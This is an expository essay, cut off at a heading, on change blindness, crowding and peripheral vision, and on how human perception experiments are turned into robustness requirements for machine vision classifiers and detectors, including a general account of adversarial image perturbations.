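# Change blindness, crowding and the use of human vision as a reference for what a machine vision system must ignore

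## Human vision as a reference for machine vision

Machine vision is the use of computer programs to extract information from images, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, which characters are on a number plate, or whether someone is waiting to cross the road. Most of these programs learn from labelled examples. No one has a full definition of a pedestrian to give them, so it is hard to say in advance what a correct program would do. Many engineers therefore use human vision as the standard. If a change to an image makes no difference to a person's answer, it should make no difference to the program's. The results of applying this standard depend heavily on how one determines that a change makes no difference to a person.

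Two photographs of the same street, taken through a windscreen, are identical except that a pedestrian at the kerb some way ahead in the first has been replaced with pavement in the second. A viewer looks at the first, then at a blank screen for a fraction of a second, then at the second, and reports no difference. Psychologists often use pairs like this. In *The hazards of perception*, Gunnell, Kunar and colleagues (2019) showed six altered driving scenes to people on a police driver-awareness course in Dorset. Of the 151 who answered the question afterwards, 114 agreed that they were surprised by how difficult the changes were to spot.

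Whether a machine should also treat the two photographs alike depends on the labels it has to choose from. A *classifier* is a system that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed set. If the labels are "town", "motorway" and "car park", both photographs show a town, and the classifier should return the same label for both. If the labels are "pedestrian ahead" and "road clear", the right answers differ, and a classifier that copied the viewer's response would get one of the photographs wrong. With these labels, the pair is a *missed relevant change*, meaning that the right answers differ but the human response does not.

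### Why engineers turn to people

An output is *invariant* under a change to the image if it stays the same, and *equivariant* if it changes in a matching way. For a system f, an image x and an alteration T, invariance means f(T(x)) = f(x), and equivariance means f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)), where T′ is the matching change in the output. Hu, Salay and colleagues, in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, illustrate both with an object detector, a system that draws a labelled rectangle, or bounding box, around each thing it finds. If a car moves twenty pixels to the left, its box should move with it, but the label "car" and the size of the box should not change. An *invariance requirement* on a classifier, which outputs only a label, is a rule that the label must not change when the input is altered in a stated way. The *human reference* is the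 measured human response used to decide which alterations the rule covers.

One argument for using human vision as a reference is that driving software takes over a job people do by eye, so it seems fair to expect its vision to be at least as steady as theirs. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, found that ResNet50, a widely used classifier, failed to recognise cars in sample photographs after changes in contrast, blur and noise that give people no trouble. They proposed requiring a system to remain stable under any image change that does not affect human decisions, and used experiments with about 2,000 people to set how much change to allow.

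*Adversarial examples* gave researchers a stronger reason to use human vision as a reference. These are images that somebody has altered on purpose, usually very slightly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. The attacker starts with a picture that the classifier labels correctly, such as an elephant, and calculates how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the probabilities the classifier assigns to its labels. The attacker then adjusts the pixels slightly to lower the probability of "elephant" or raise that of a chosen alternative, such as "clock", and repeats this until the label changes. To a casual viewer, the picture still shows an elephant, perhaps with a little grain.

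Strictly, one would have to ask a person every time whether an altered input still had the same right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the right answer as O(x), the label given by an oracle, which in practice is a panel of human labellers. An adversarial example in the broad sense is any input x* that an attacker has built so that f(x*) ≠ O(x*). An attack program cannot query a panel at each step, so researchers use a *pixel-change bound* instead. In its most common form, no colour value of any pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, typically 4 or 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers assume that O(x*) = O(x) within the bound, although the bound contains no measurement of any person. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving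 exponential misalignment*, write only that it "often" makes the alteration imperceptible.

Researchers have worked for more than a decade on classifiers whose labels hold steady when an attacker changes each pixel within a small bound, and the problem is still open. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this robustness does not make a classifier categorize images as people do. The team tested four strong classifiers trained to be robust, the best of which labelled 79.7 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and 62.3 percent when an attacker could shift every pixel by up to 4 levels. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of these classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images built to set it against another classifier, each classifier predicted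 an individual's choices about as well as a coin toss (48.6 to 51.3 percent), whereas the majority view of other people predicted them 85.0 to 86.8 percent of the time. That test is harsh, since the team built the images to split these classifiers. But 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images also agreed with individual people less often (67.3 percent) than people agreed with one another (81.3 percent).

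The bound also overstates some changes and understates others. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation produces a large pixel distance, although a viewer hardly notices it. Conversely, removing a small object can produce a small distance even when the object matters. Suppose the road photograph measures 1,920 by 1,080 pixels and the pedestrian covers 12 by 30 of them. Painting the pedestrian out alters 360 pixels in about two million. If each of their three colour values shifts by 100 levels, the Euclidean distance between the photographs (the square root of the summed squared differences, with each value rescaled to run from 0 to 1) is about 13. Faint grain that shifts every value in the photograph by 4 levels gives a distance of about 39. An engineer who sets a Euclidean bound of 39 so that the classifier ignores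 the grain therefore also requires it to ignore whether the pedestrian is there.

A limit on the largest single shift would do better here, since 100 levels is far more than 4, but it also fails in some cases. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a pattern of at most 16 levels made a photographed cat look like a shower-curtain print.

### Four measurements under one name

Even if the engineers study people instead of using pixel distances, "humans are invariant to this change" can mean four different things. Whether it is true of the road photographs depends on which meaning they use.

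Invariance can mean that people give both images the same label. The experimenter shows each photograph on its own and asks the question that the classifier has to answer. With time to look along the kerb, people will say "pedestrian ahead" for one and "road clear" for the other, so they are not invariant by this measure. They don't have to notice a change, because they aren't comparing the images. The result depends on the question, since everyone answers "town" for both images when asked "town or motorway?". It also depends on viewing time, since many viewers might well answer "road clear" for both after a quarter of a second.

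"Invisible" can mean that people who see both images report no difference, which is why the viewer in the opening case seemed invariant. But whether people report a change is a poor guide to whether the label should change. If the first photograph is darkened by a third, most viewers will remark on it at once but still say "pedestrian ahead". In the earlier of their two papers, Hu and colleagues reason that a machine must ignore any change shown to be invisible to humans, whereas each visible change needs its own argument. That reasoning is sound if "invisible" is meant in the strict sense. If it only means that nobody mentioned a difference, the same reasoning would justify ignoring the deletion of the pedestrian.

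A stricter test requires the viewer to choose. The experimenter shows the original and then two candidates, an exact copy and the version without the pedestrian, and the viewer must pick the altered one. Somebody with no information will be right half the time, so invariance in this sense means scoring at chance. People who report no change can still score well above chance.

*Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematical treatment of such judgements, explains how. It separates *sensitivity*, how well an observer's impressions distinguish changed pairs from unchanged ones, from *criterion*, how strong an impression must be before the observer will say "changed". Both come out of two rates. H is the share of changed pairs to which the observer says "changed" (hits), and F is the share of unchanged pairs that get the same answer (false alarms). With z as the function that turns a proportion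 into a position on the standard normal curve,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where d′ is sensitivity and c the criterion. A cautious viewer who reports 50 of 100 real changes, and raises 2 false alarms over 100 unchanged pairs, has a d′ of about 2.05 and a criterion of about 1.03. A bolder viewer with 84 hits and 16 false alarms has a d′ of about 1.99 and a criterion of zero. Their eyes are equally good. On the theory's usual assumptions (normally distributed impressions of equal spread, independent for the two candidates), both should pick the altered image about 92 percent of the time, although one of them let half the changes pass without comment. An experiment that contains no unchanged pairs cannot tell caution from blindness.

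Veerabadran and colleagues have evidence that this matters for adversarial images. They showed people two altered versions of one picture, side by side and with no time limit, and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The maximum change to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 levels. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, participants tended to choose the version that neural networks also rated as more cat-like. The effect was small, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two. Participants judged resemblance rather than which image had changed, so this is not quite the forced choice described above. Even so, alterations that a casual viewer would dismiss as noise, and that don't change the picture's label, shifted people's choices.

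Finally, "invariant" can mean that a formula for predicting perceived difference returns a low score. The advantage of a formula is that it needs no viewers, so a computer can score a million image pairs overnight. The visual-change score of Hu and colleagues in the 2022 paper is one example. A formula that pools differences over the whole frame will give the road photographs a score close to zero because the pedestrian occupies so little of the frame.

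These formulas have a mixed record at best as substitutes for human viewers. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural study in which no pixel norm matched what people perceived as a small change. Several more elaborate measures also failed, including one built on a neural network's internal representation. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes imperceptible alterations that often change which of two images a formula rates as more similar to a third, without changing which one people choose. In the earlier paper by Hu and colleagues, a visibility formula was used to find how much random noise a street photograph could take before the noise showed, and the result was a variance of 0.067. The paper does not state the brightness scale, but on the usual scale from 0 to 1 this is a standard deviation of about 0.26. It is hard to believe that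 anyone would miss noise equal to a quarter of the range from black to white.

A perfect formula for the distance between images is probably unattainable. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always places images with the same label closer together than images with different labels is as hard as classifying the images. With such a distance, one could label any new image by copying the label of the nearest labelled image.

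### Where the eye is looking

Even a forced-choice score holds only for the conditions of the test, most importantly where the viewer is looking. *Central vision* covers the point of gaze and a degree or so around it, where the image lands on the fovea, a small, densely packed patch of the retina. *Peripheral vision* is everything further out. The fovea makes up 1 percent or less of the retina's surface but accounts for half of the visual cortex, according to *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*. Sharpness falls with *eccentricity*, the angular distance from the point of gaze, roughly as 2/(2 + E) for an eccentricity of E degrees, which gives a half at 2 degrees, a quarter at 6 and a sixteenth at 30. An ordinary camera sensor samples its whole frame at one density, so a pedestrian whom the viewer misses at 20 degrees may be clear in the image file.

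People make up for their coarse peripheral vision by moving their eyes. *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* describes about three movements a second, with pauses of 200 to 300 milliseconds between them. People take in little during each movement, which lasts 20 to 50 milliseconds. None of this is obvious to the viewer. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* calls it a paradox that people have the impression of a detailed scene stretching far beyond the point of gaze.

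Three kinds of human visual failure occur both in the laboratory and in everyday life. *Change blindness* is failure to notice a visible change between two views, usually because something interrupts or masks the moment of change. *Crowding* is inability to identify an object because of other objects near it, although the viewer can still tell that something is there. *Inattentional blindness* is failure to report a visible but unexpected object while attention is on another task. Crowding limits vision more than blur does, although the two are easily confused. *Pooling of continuous features provides a unifying account of crowding* notes that a person could read a whole page of 12-point text without moving the eyes if sharpness were the only limit.

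Researchers need a record of gaze to tell change blindness from inattentional blindness. In *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, Swan, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a driving simulator in which a pedestrian appeared at a junction while the driver was looking at traffic on the other side. They counted a miss as change blindness only if the spot had been visible to the driver both before and after the pedestrian appeared. A driver who had never looked near the spot beforehand would have missed the pedestrian for another reason, such as inattentional blindness. By that standard, the 16 drivers with normal vision missed 6.3 percent of the pedestrians. These drivers had practised the task and had been told to press a button whenever a pedestrian suddenly appeared.

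## How human experiments are turned into requirements on a classifier

In 2020, Hu and colleagues used a formula in place of human viewers, and in 2022 they added answers from real viewers. Their rule is that a system must ignore any change people cannot see. Before a computer can check this rule, an engineer has to define the change mathematically, specify the range of settings over which the rule applies, and state which outputs should be invariant and which equivariant.

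The worked example used noise, which is easy to define as a random value, drawn from a normal distribution, added to every pixel. Research on vision suggests that people recognise objects through a fair amount of it. To find the range of noise, a program raised the variance step by step until the noise counted as visible under VSNR (visual signal-to-noise ratio), a visibility formula. For a street photograph, this gave a variance of 0.067, which is implausibly high.

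Hu and colleagues then added noise with a variance of only 0.001 to the photograph and ran YOLO v4, an object detector. The detector labelled a street sign as a traffic light. It also found a car that it had missed in the clean photograph. This counts as a failure too, because a plain invariance requirement like this one penalises any change in the set of detections, even one that corrects a mistake.

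### From a hazard checklist to eight changes

The 2022 paper starts from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of 1,470 hazards for computer vision systems, sorted by where they arise: the light source, the medium the light travels through, the object, the observer (usually a camera) or the algorithm. Hu and colleagues kept 954 entries. They removed those about the algorithm, which concern the program rather than the image, those about the number of observers, and those about time, because altering a single image cannot represent a change over time.

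Of 50 ready-made image transformations from two software collections, 45 matched a hazard on the checklist. Defocus blur, for instance, matches an entry about the camera's focus. Thirty-one of the 45 can vary smoothly in strength. Keeping one per checklist entry left eight: contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, colour jitter, JPEG compression, Gaussian noise, and changes to the red, green and blue values.

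The setting of a transformation is a poor guide to how much it affects a viewer. Brightening a dark photograph makes the objects in it easier to see, while the same setting applied to a bright photograph washes them out. Hu and colleagues therefore measure each change by its estimated effect on the picture, using a score they call visual change, or Δv:

Δv(x, x′) = 0 if VSNR(x, x′) = ∞ or VIF(x, x′) > 1, and 1 − VIF(x, x′) otherwise.

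Here x is the original image and x′ the altered version. VSNR returns infinity when it predicts that a change is invisible. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a second formula, visual information fidelity (VIF), as the estimated information a person can extract from the altered image divided by the estimated information they can extract from the original. To calculate these estimates, the formula breaks each image into patterns of detail at different scales and treats the human visual system as a source of noise. Δv is 0 when VIF is 1, meaning that no information has been lost, and 1 when all the information has been lost.

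A VIF above 1 means that the change improved the picture. Such changes also get a Δv of 0, because they do not make recognition harder. They therefore fall inside any permitted range, even when the improvement reveals a car that nobody could make out before, which should change the classifier's answer.

### A fifth of a second per picture

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each picture, including the originals, appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise that cut short further processing in the brain. The participant then chose "car" or "not car". Because 200 milliseconds is too short for a viewer to look at one part of a picture and then another, the task partly tests peripheral vision, and a longer look could give a different range. The human baseline is therefore people's accuracy at a glance, which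 can be lower than the accuracy of the labellers who supplied the right answers at their own pace.

For each of the eight changes, the team made 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs and collected five answers for every image. That gave 40,000 answers to altered photographs and 40,000 to originals. No participant saw more than one version of a photograph, so the team calculated how often answers stayed the same after a change by comparing the answers of different people.

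This experiment measures invariance by having people label each image on its own, which is one of the four methods described earlier. It then expresses the result on a scale that comes from a formula.

Hu and colleagues sorted the pairs into intervals by Δv, smoothed the results and compared each interval with a baseline to find where people begin to fail. The baseline for accuracy is how often people labelled the originals correctly, and for agreement it is how often the answers to the two versions matched among the 5 percent of pairs with the least visible change. They used a one-sided binomial test, which gives the probability of a result at least as low as the one observed if performance had not changed. The *human-tolerated range* runs from zero to the Δv at which performance drops significantly. Its upper limit is t_c for accuracy (correctness) and t_p for agreement (prediction).

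The paper's formal rule places the threshold at the first interval where the probability that performance is below the baseline is 5 percent or more. Taken literally, this would end the range almost at once, because a harmless change is about as likely to leave the measured score just below the baseline as just above it. Elsewhere the paper describes the threshold as the point of a significant drop, and the high values it reports fit that description better.

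"Tolerated" therefore means that the experiment did not detect a drop in accuracy. Suppose people label 95 percent of the originals correctly and an interval contains 125 answers. If the change had no effect, they would make about 6 mistakes, but the test detects a drop only at 11 or more. An interval with 10 mistakes, an error rate of 8 percent instead of 5, would still count as tolerated. With fewer answers per interval, larger drops would go undetected and the tolerated range would tend to widen.

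For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, the experiment gave these limits:

| Change | Limit for accuracy (t_c) | Limit for agreement (t_p) |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
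| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

(For brightness, the running text of the paper gives 0.8 and 0.86 instead.)

For contrast, people's accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.77, but their answers began to shift at 0.28. This can happen because accuracy counts mistakes regardless of which pictures they fall on. If people misjudge 10 of 100 originals and a different 10 of the altered versions, accuracy is 90 percent both times, although 20 answers have changed.

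The frost result is harder to explain, because agreement held up at levels of frost where accuracy had already fallen, and accuracy cannot fall unless some answers change. The most likely reason is that different people labelled the two versions of each picture. People sometimes disagree even about nearly identical pictures, so agreement starts lower and a small further drop is harder to detect.

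The limits apply only to the task and kind of image used to measure them. When Hu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller and blurrier, the accuracy limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61. Two random subsets of the ImageNet images, each containing 60 percent of them, produced curves statistically indistinguishable from those for the full set, so an engineer can reuse the limits for new photographs of the same kind.

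### The two requirements

*Correctness-preservation* requires accuracy on altered images to be no lower than on the originals. With f for the classifier and O for the right answer, as before, the requirement for a classifier is

P[f(x′) = O(x′) | Δv(x, x′) ≤ t_c] ≥ P[f(x) = O(x)].

The left side is the share of altered images within the human-tolerated range that the classifier labels correctly, and the right side is the same share for the originals. Checking this requires labelled images. In practice, each altered image is given the label of its original, so the test assumes that the alteration has not changed the right answer, much as a pixel-change bound does.

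*Prediction-preservation* requires the answers to match and needs no labels:

P[f(x′) = f(x) | Δv(x, x′) ≤ t_p] ≥ P[f(x′) = f(x) | Δv(x, x′) ≤ ε].

Here ε is a very small visual change. Hu and colleagues ask only that answers be as stable across the whole range as they are under very small changes. A right side of 1 would require the classifier never to change an answer, which they considered unattainable.

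ResNet50, the classifier from the earlier examples, fails both requirements for frost. Correctness-preservation covers frosted photographs with a Δv of up to 0.84. ResNet50 correctly sorted 99.57 percent of the originals into car and not car, but only 99.07 percent of these frosted versions. Its mistakes more than doubled, and it missed the requirement by half a percentage point. Prediction-preservation covers frost up to a Δv of 0.91. ResNet50 kept its answer for 99.2 percent of the least frosted photographs and 99.11 percent of those across the whole range, so it missed this requirement by 0.09 percentage points.

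For contrast, prediction-preservation would apply only up to 0.28. Between 0.28 and 0.77, the classifier could change any number of answers as long as it corrected at least as many as it newly got wrong.

A classifier can satisfy either requirement even if it is inaccurate on the original images. In an example from the paper, ResNet50 correctly identifies one of three cars and two of six brightened or darkened versions. Its accuracy is one third both times, so it satisfies correctness-preservation. It fails prediction-preservation because it keeps its original prediction for all three of the least altered versions but for only five of the six overall.

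An engineer can test only a sample of images, so the method adds a margin for sampling error. The program draws batches of photographs, alters them within the range, and calculates the average shortfall and its standard deviation. The classifier passes with 95 percent confidence only if the average shortfall plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less.

None of the 13 classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested passed, partly because of the margin. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet50 fell short on accuracy by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With that spread, it would have needed to be a full point more accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. It already labelled 99.53 percent of the clean ones correctly, so it could not have passed without a smaller spread.

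On ImageNet, nearly all the shortfalls were about half a percentage point or less, and several classifiers slightly exceeded the requirement for keeping their answers (prediction-preservation). On CIFAR-10, one classifier's accuracy fell by eight points under changes in contrast. The classifiers also ranked differently on the two requirements, and the one that came first for accuracy under Gaussian noise was second to last for keeping its answers.

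### From a threshold to a whole curve

A threshold doesn't show how fast people's performance falls beyond it. Shen and colleagues therefore compared people and classifiers over the full range of Δv from 0 to 1. They tested 14 kinds of image corruption with 7,718 participants and replaced the car question with a choice among 16 categories. They kept the rest of the protocol, including the 200-millisecond view and the noise patch. They collected about 70,000 answers to corrupted images and 50,000 to originals.

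For each kind of corruption, they plotted performance against Δv for people and for each classifier, and calculated the area under each curve. Two indices compare the areas:

HMRI = 1 − A(h > m)/A(h)  and  MRSI = A(m > h)/A(m).

Two indices compare the human and machine performance curves across levels of image corruption. The human-relative model robustness index (HMRI) is based on the area between the curves where people do better, and it reaches 1 only if the classifier at least matches people at every level. The model robustness superiority index (MRSI) is based on the area where the machine does better, and it is above 0 if the classifier beats people at any level. For accuracy under median blur, a standard ResNet50 had an HMRI of 0.635 and an MRSI of 0. It never beat people, and the area under its curve was a little under two thirds of theirs. Further training on blurred images raised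 its HMRI to 0.828.

Under Gaussian noise, none of the 21 classifiers reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, but three reached it for consistency, meaning how well they kept their answers as noise was added. Those three were also more accurate than people under very heavy noise (Δv above 0.85). Under light noise, all 21 were more consistent than people, but that comparison is uneven because a classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, whereas the human figure again compares the answers of different people.

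People responded in much the same way to four kinds of noise, and the same was true of five kinds of blur, so an engineer could test people on one type from each group and reuse the result for the others. Classifiers' performance varied across the noises and was generally better with uniform than with Gaussian noise. To find such groups with less effort, Shen and colleagues proposed showing people corrupted images and asking whether the same kind of corruption had produced them. Participants in that test compare the type of corruption rather than the content of the images.

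### From labels to boxes

A driving system has to find pedestrians as well as label them. *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) splits object detection into locating an object and classifying it. The probability of getting both right is the probability of locating the object multiplied by the probability of classifying it correctly once it has been located. The same multiplication applies to precision, the share of a detector's reports that are correct.

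The split allows each part to have its own human experiment with a time limit. *Reliability Requirements*, an online supplement to the paper, proves that a detector that meets the requirement for each part also meets the requirement for the whole. The proof sets the overall limit on alteration at the smallest of the limits for the parts. Overall precision is the product of the precision for each part, so it cannot fall within that limit if neither factor does. However, a detector can meet the overall requirement without meeting the requirement for each part. For example, if an alteration raises precision in locating objects from 0.8 to 0.9 but lowers precision in classifying them from 0.9 to 0.85, the product rises from 0.72 to 0.765, and the detector passes overall despite having become worse at classifying objects.

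Testing locating and classifying separately can reveal differences between detectors with the same overall score. Two detectors both had an average precision of 0.39 at finding people in photographs, but on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they met the requirements, one scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for classifying, while the other scored 0.81 and 0.73. The human data behind these requirements are narrower than those for classification. According to *Human Experiment*, another part of the supplement, participants saw only two kinds of alteration, frost and brightness.

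Some recent work sets the range by the conditions a system will meet in use, without measuring people. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) proposes that every performance requirement include an explicit description of the conditions in which it must hold, including a degraded camera sensor. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) applies similar reasoning to pedestrian detection. Its tests found that the detector systematically missed children and also failed in 50 percent fog. The paper counts both as violations because the system could plausibly encounter children and fog of that density, regardless of how well a driver would have seen the same pedestrians. This approach can demand more than one based on human vision, as when fog on a road is too thick for people to see through, or less, as when people can tolerate distortions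 that do not occur on roads.

### What the requirements cover

Both of Hu and colleagues' requirements are averages over many images. In the frost example, ResNet50 would have met prediction-preservation by keeping 99.2 percent of its answers, even if the 8 in every 1,000 that changed were all for cars half hidden behind other cars. Meeting the requirement therefore doesn't guarantee that the answer will stay the same for any particular pair of photographs.

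A second limit comes from Δv. VIF adds up information over the whole frame, and the pedestrian in the road photographs covers only 0.017 percent of it. If every pixel carried the same amount of information and the pedestrian's patch lost all of it, Δv would be about 0.0002. A figure with a sharp outline probably carries more information than an equal area of tarmac, but even at twenty times the average, Δv would be only 0.0035, below the 0.005 that Shen and colleagues give for a photograph with minimal frost.

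Strictly speaking, neither the score nor the requirements apply to this pair. VIF suits changes that weaken the signal and add noise locally, and painting out a pedestrian is not a change of that kind. A requirement for frost covers only images made by the frost program, which does not remove pedestrians. The 2020 paper also excluded edits with no simple mathematical definition, such as a change to a pedestrian's clothes. But if an engineer applied the limit of 0.84 to every kind of change, the photographs with and without the pedestrian would count as equivalent, because their Δv is below the limit by a very wide margin.

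Frost can also hide a pedestrian without any such misreading. The limit of 0.84 comes from people recognising cars in ImageNet photographs, where the subject often fills much of the frame. Frost that leaves a large car recognisable could cover a distant pedestrian. Hu and colleagues state that the human data hold only for the task, image type and type of change tested, so a requirement for pedestrian detection needs an experiment with pedestrians at realistic sizes.

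Changes of position and angle need a different formula, and the available ones do not match people well. In *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024) measured how much a natural photograph must be rotated, shifted or enlarged before people can pick out the altered version 75 percent of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. The thresholds were 3.6 degrees for rotation, 0.23 degrees of visual angle for shifts and 3 percent for enlargement. The team then calculated equivalent thresholds for six image-quality formulas, four of them based on neural networks. To put the formulas on a common scale, they used a database of human ratings of distorted images and a further 1,500 forced choices by five observers.

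None of the six formulas matched people on every kind of change. On ImageNet photographs, their thresholds for rotation lay between 0.11 and 0.22 degrees, 16 to 33 times smaller than the human threshold. Their thresholds for enlargement were under 1 percent. For shifts, two of the six came close to the human threshold, though with wide margins of error. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, most of the formulas were less sensitive to enlargement than people are, so an engineer cannot correct for the mismatch with a single factor. VIF was not among the six, so these results are not direct evidence of how it handles frost or noise. They do show that a formula can track people's ratings of image quality and still be wrong about how large a change must be before people see it.

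The method's greatest omission is change over time. Hu and colleagues removed the time-related hazards from their checklist before they chose any transformations, and their participants labelled one picture at a time. Participants were never shown a road with a pedestrian and then the same road without one, or asked whether anything had changed. The human-tolerated range therefore doesn't measure how well people notice changes. To measure this, an engineer would have to show people both images, and the result would depend heavily on what they saw between the two.

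## Change blindness and what it shows about human comparison of images

People usually notice a change because they see it happen, and rarely because they compare two pictures in memory. When a pedestrian vanishes from one frame to the next, the light at that spot changes abruptly, and the visual system reacts much as it does to movement. In an otherwise still picture, this signal draws attention to the right place almost at once. A blank screen between the frames causes abrupt changes everywhere, so the signal from the pedestrian no longer stands out. Blinks and eye movements, which smear the image across the retina, have the same effect. The viewer then has to remember the first picture and check it against the second, which people do badly.

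An interruption can make people miss a change without covering it. *Change Blindness as a Result of 'Mudsplashes'* (1999) describes experiments in which a few small, high-contrast shapes appeared briefly on a picture, like mud hitting a windscreen, while something elsewhere in the picture changed. People missed large changes that were in plain view.

### The flicker experiment

The best-known demonstration of change blindness came out of research on driving. Rensink (2018), in *To Have Seen or Not to Have Seen*, recalls working in the 1990s at a Nissan-funded laboratory, where one question was why drivers collide with pedestrians, cars and even trains directly in front of them in good visibility. Other researchers had found that people miss large changes made during an eye movement, but the laboratory could not afford the fast cameras needed to time a change that way. Rensink replaced the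 blur of the eye movement with a short blank screen. He hoped this would delay detection by about a second, but the first colleague to try it searched for far longer.

Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997), in *To See or Not to See*, then used the method on 48 colour photographs of real scenes. In each, they removed, moved or recoloured an object. Each image appeared for 240 milliseconds, followed by a grey blank for 80 milliseconds. The original appeared twice, then the altered version twice, so the picture changed every 640 milliseconds. The cycle repeated until the viewer pressed a key or 60 seconds had passed. Viewers could move their eyes freely and knew what kinds of change to expect. They had to describe the change, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Ten people took part in each experiment.

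Five other people had briefly described each photograph beforehand. The team called an object *central* if at least three of the five mentioned it and *marginal* if none did. On average, viewers found changes to central objects after 7.3 alternations, or 4.7 seconds. Changes to marginal objects took 17.1 alternations, or 10.9 seconds, although the altered areas were about a fifth larger. Viewers took 10.4 seconds to notice that a railing behind some people had shifted by 3 degrees, but 2.6 seconds to notice that a helicopter had moved about as far. For some photographs, they needed more than 80 alternations, or about 50 seconds.

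Without the blanks, the same changes took 0.9 seconds on average, and it no longer mattered whether the object was central or marginal.

To test whether 240 milliseconds was too short to commit a picture to memory, the team removed only the blanks between identical pictures, so that each version stayed on the screen for 560 milliseconds at a time. Detection hardly improved. A third experiment tested whether the flicker made the objects themselves hard to see. A word or two naming part of the scene appeared for 3 seconds before each trial. When the cue always named the part that changed, viewers found the changes much faster, and the difference between central and marginal objects was no longer statistically significant. Misleading cues slowed them slightly, if at all. Because viewers found the changes easily when they knew where to look, the objects must have been visible through the flicker.

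Rensink summarises later experiments with simpler displays, which suggest that a person can track only about four items for changes at a time. If a viewer is tracking four of the 40 objects in a street scene, and one object picked at random changes once during a blank, there is a one in ten chance that the viewer was tracking it.

### A swapped stranger and a slow fade

In *Failure to detect changes to people during a real-world interaction* (1998), Simons and Levin tested change blindness during a conversation, which is closer to everyday seeing than watching photographs flicker on a screen. An experimenter holding a map asked pedestrians on the Cornell University campus for directions. After 10 to 15 seconds, two people carrying a door walked between the experimenter and the pedestrian. While the door blocked the pedestrian's view for about a second, the experimenter changed places with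 one of the carriers. The new experimenter wore different clothes, differed in height by about 5 centimetres and had a clearly different voice. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed the change.

The seven who noticed the switch were all students of roughly the experimenters' age, and those who missed it were older. Simons and Levin suspected that people attend to the individual features of members of their own social group but register only the category of everyone else. To test this, the same two experimenters dressed as construction workers and approached 12 students. Four reported the switch when asked whether they had seen anything unusual, and five missed it. The other three reported nothing unusual but claimed, when asked directly, to have noticed the switch. None of the three could accurately describe a difference between the two men, so the direct question probably prompted the claim.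 The result fits the prediction, though the groups were small.

One student who missed the switch explained that she had noticed only that the man was a construction worker. That would be enough for a classifier whose labels were occupations, but if the labels were the men's names, she would have missed a relevant change.

People can also miss a change when nothing interrupts their view. In *Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption*, Simons, Franconeri and Reimer (2000) made photographs fade into altered versions over 12 seconds, so slowly that no sudden signal revealed the change. Other participants saw the original for 11.25 seconds, a blank for 250 milliseconds, and then the altered version. Everyone knew that something would change and had to click on it. As controls, one group saw the pictures swap instantly, and another saw only one version of each picture and guessed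 what might change.

| | Instant swap | Blank between pictures | 12-second fade | Guess from one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object added or removed | 97% | 57.4% | 64.3% | 16.1% |
| Object changes colour | 92% | 41% | 31% | 20% |

For added and removed objects, detection rates with the blank and the fade did not differ statistically significantly. For colours, people detected fewer changes with the fade, although the change happened in full view. The true rates are probably lower than the measured ones, because a lucky click counted as a detection. People saw only about 14 percent of the colour fades if those who missed one guessed as well as the guessing group.

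Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a fade rely on the change to catch their eye and so don't try to memorise the picture. One participant in a pilot study instead studied the picture at the start, closed her eyes until the fade was over and then looked for what was different.

Added and removed objects covered between 0.42 and 9.51 percent of the picture, but neither their area nor the difference in contrast or colour correlated reliably with detection. When a blank separated the two pictures, people found colour changes with less difference in contrast slightly more often. Most people saw each of these changes when the pictures were swapped instantly, so size may still matter for other changes. But a formula based on area, contrast or colour would have been little use for predicting which of these changes people would miss.

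More recently, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024), in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, showed people a 20-second video in which a large central area, such as a wall or a car, gradually changed colour over 16 seconds, for example from yellow to orange. The video also contained three quicker changes. Of 417 people, seven reported the slow change afterwards and another seven gave ambiguous answers. The other 96.6 percent did not mention it, even though they had just answered a question about the colour of that area. Because the steps in such a change are too small to notice one by one, there is a separate logical problem with any rule that treats unnoticed changes as harmless.

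### What happens to the first picture

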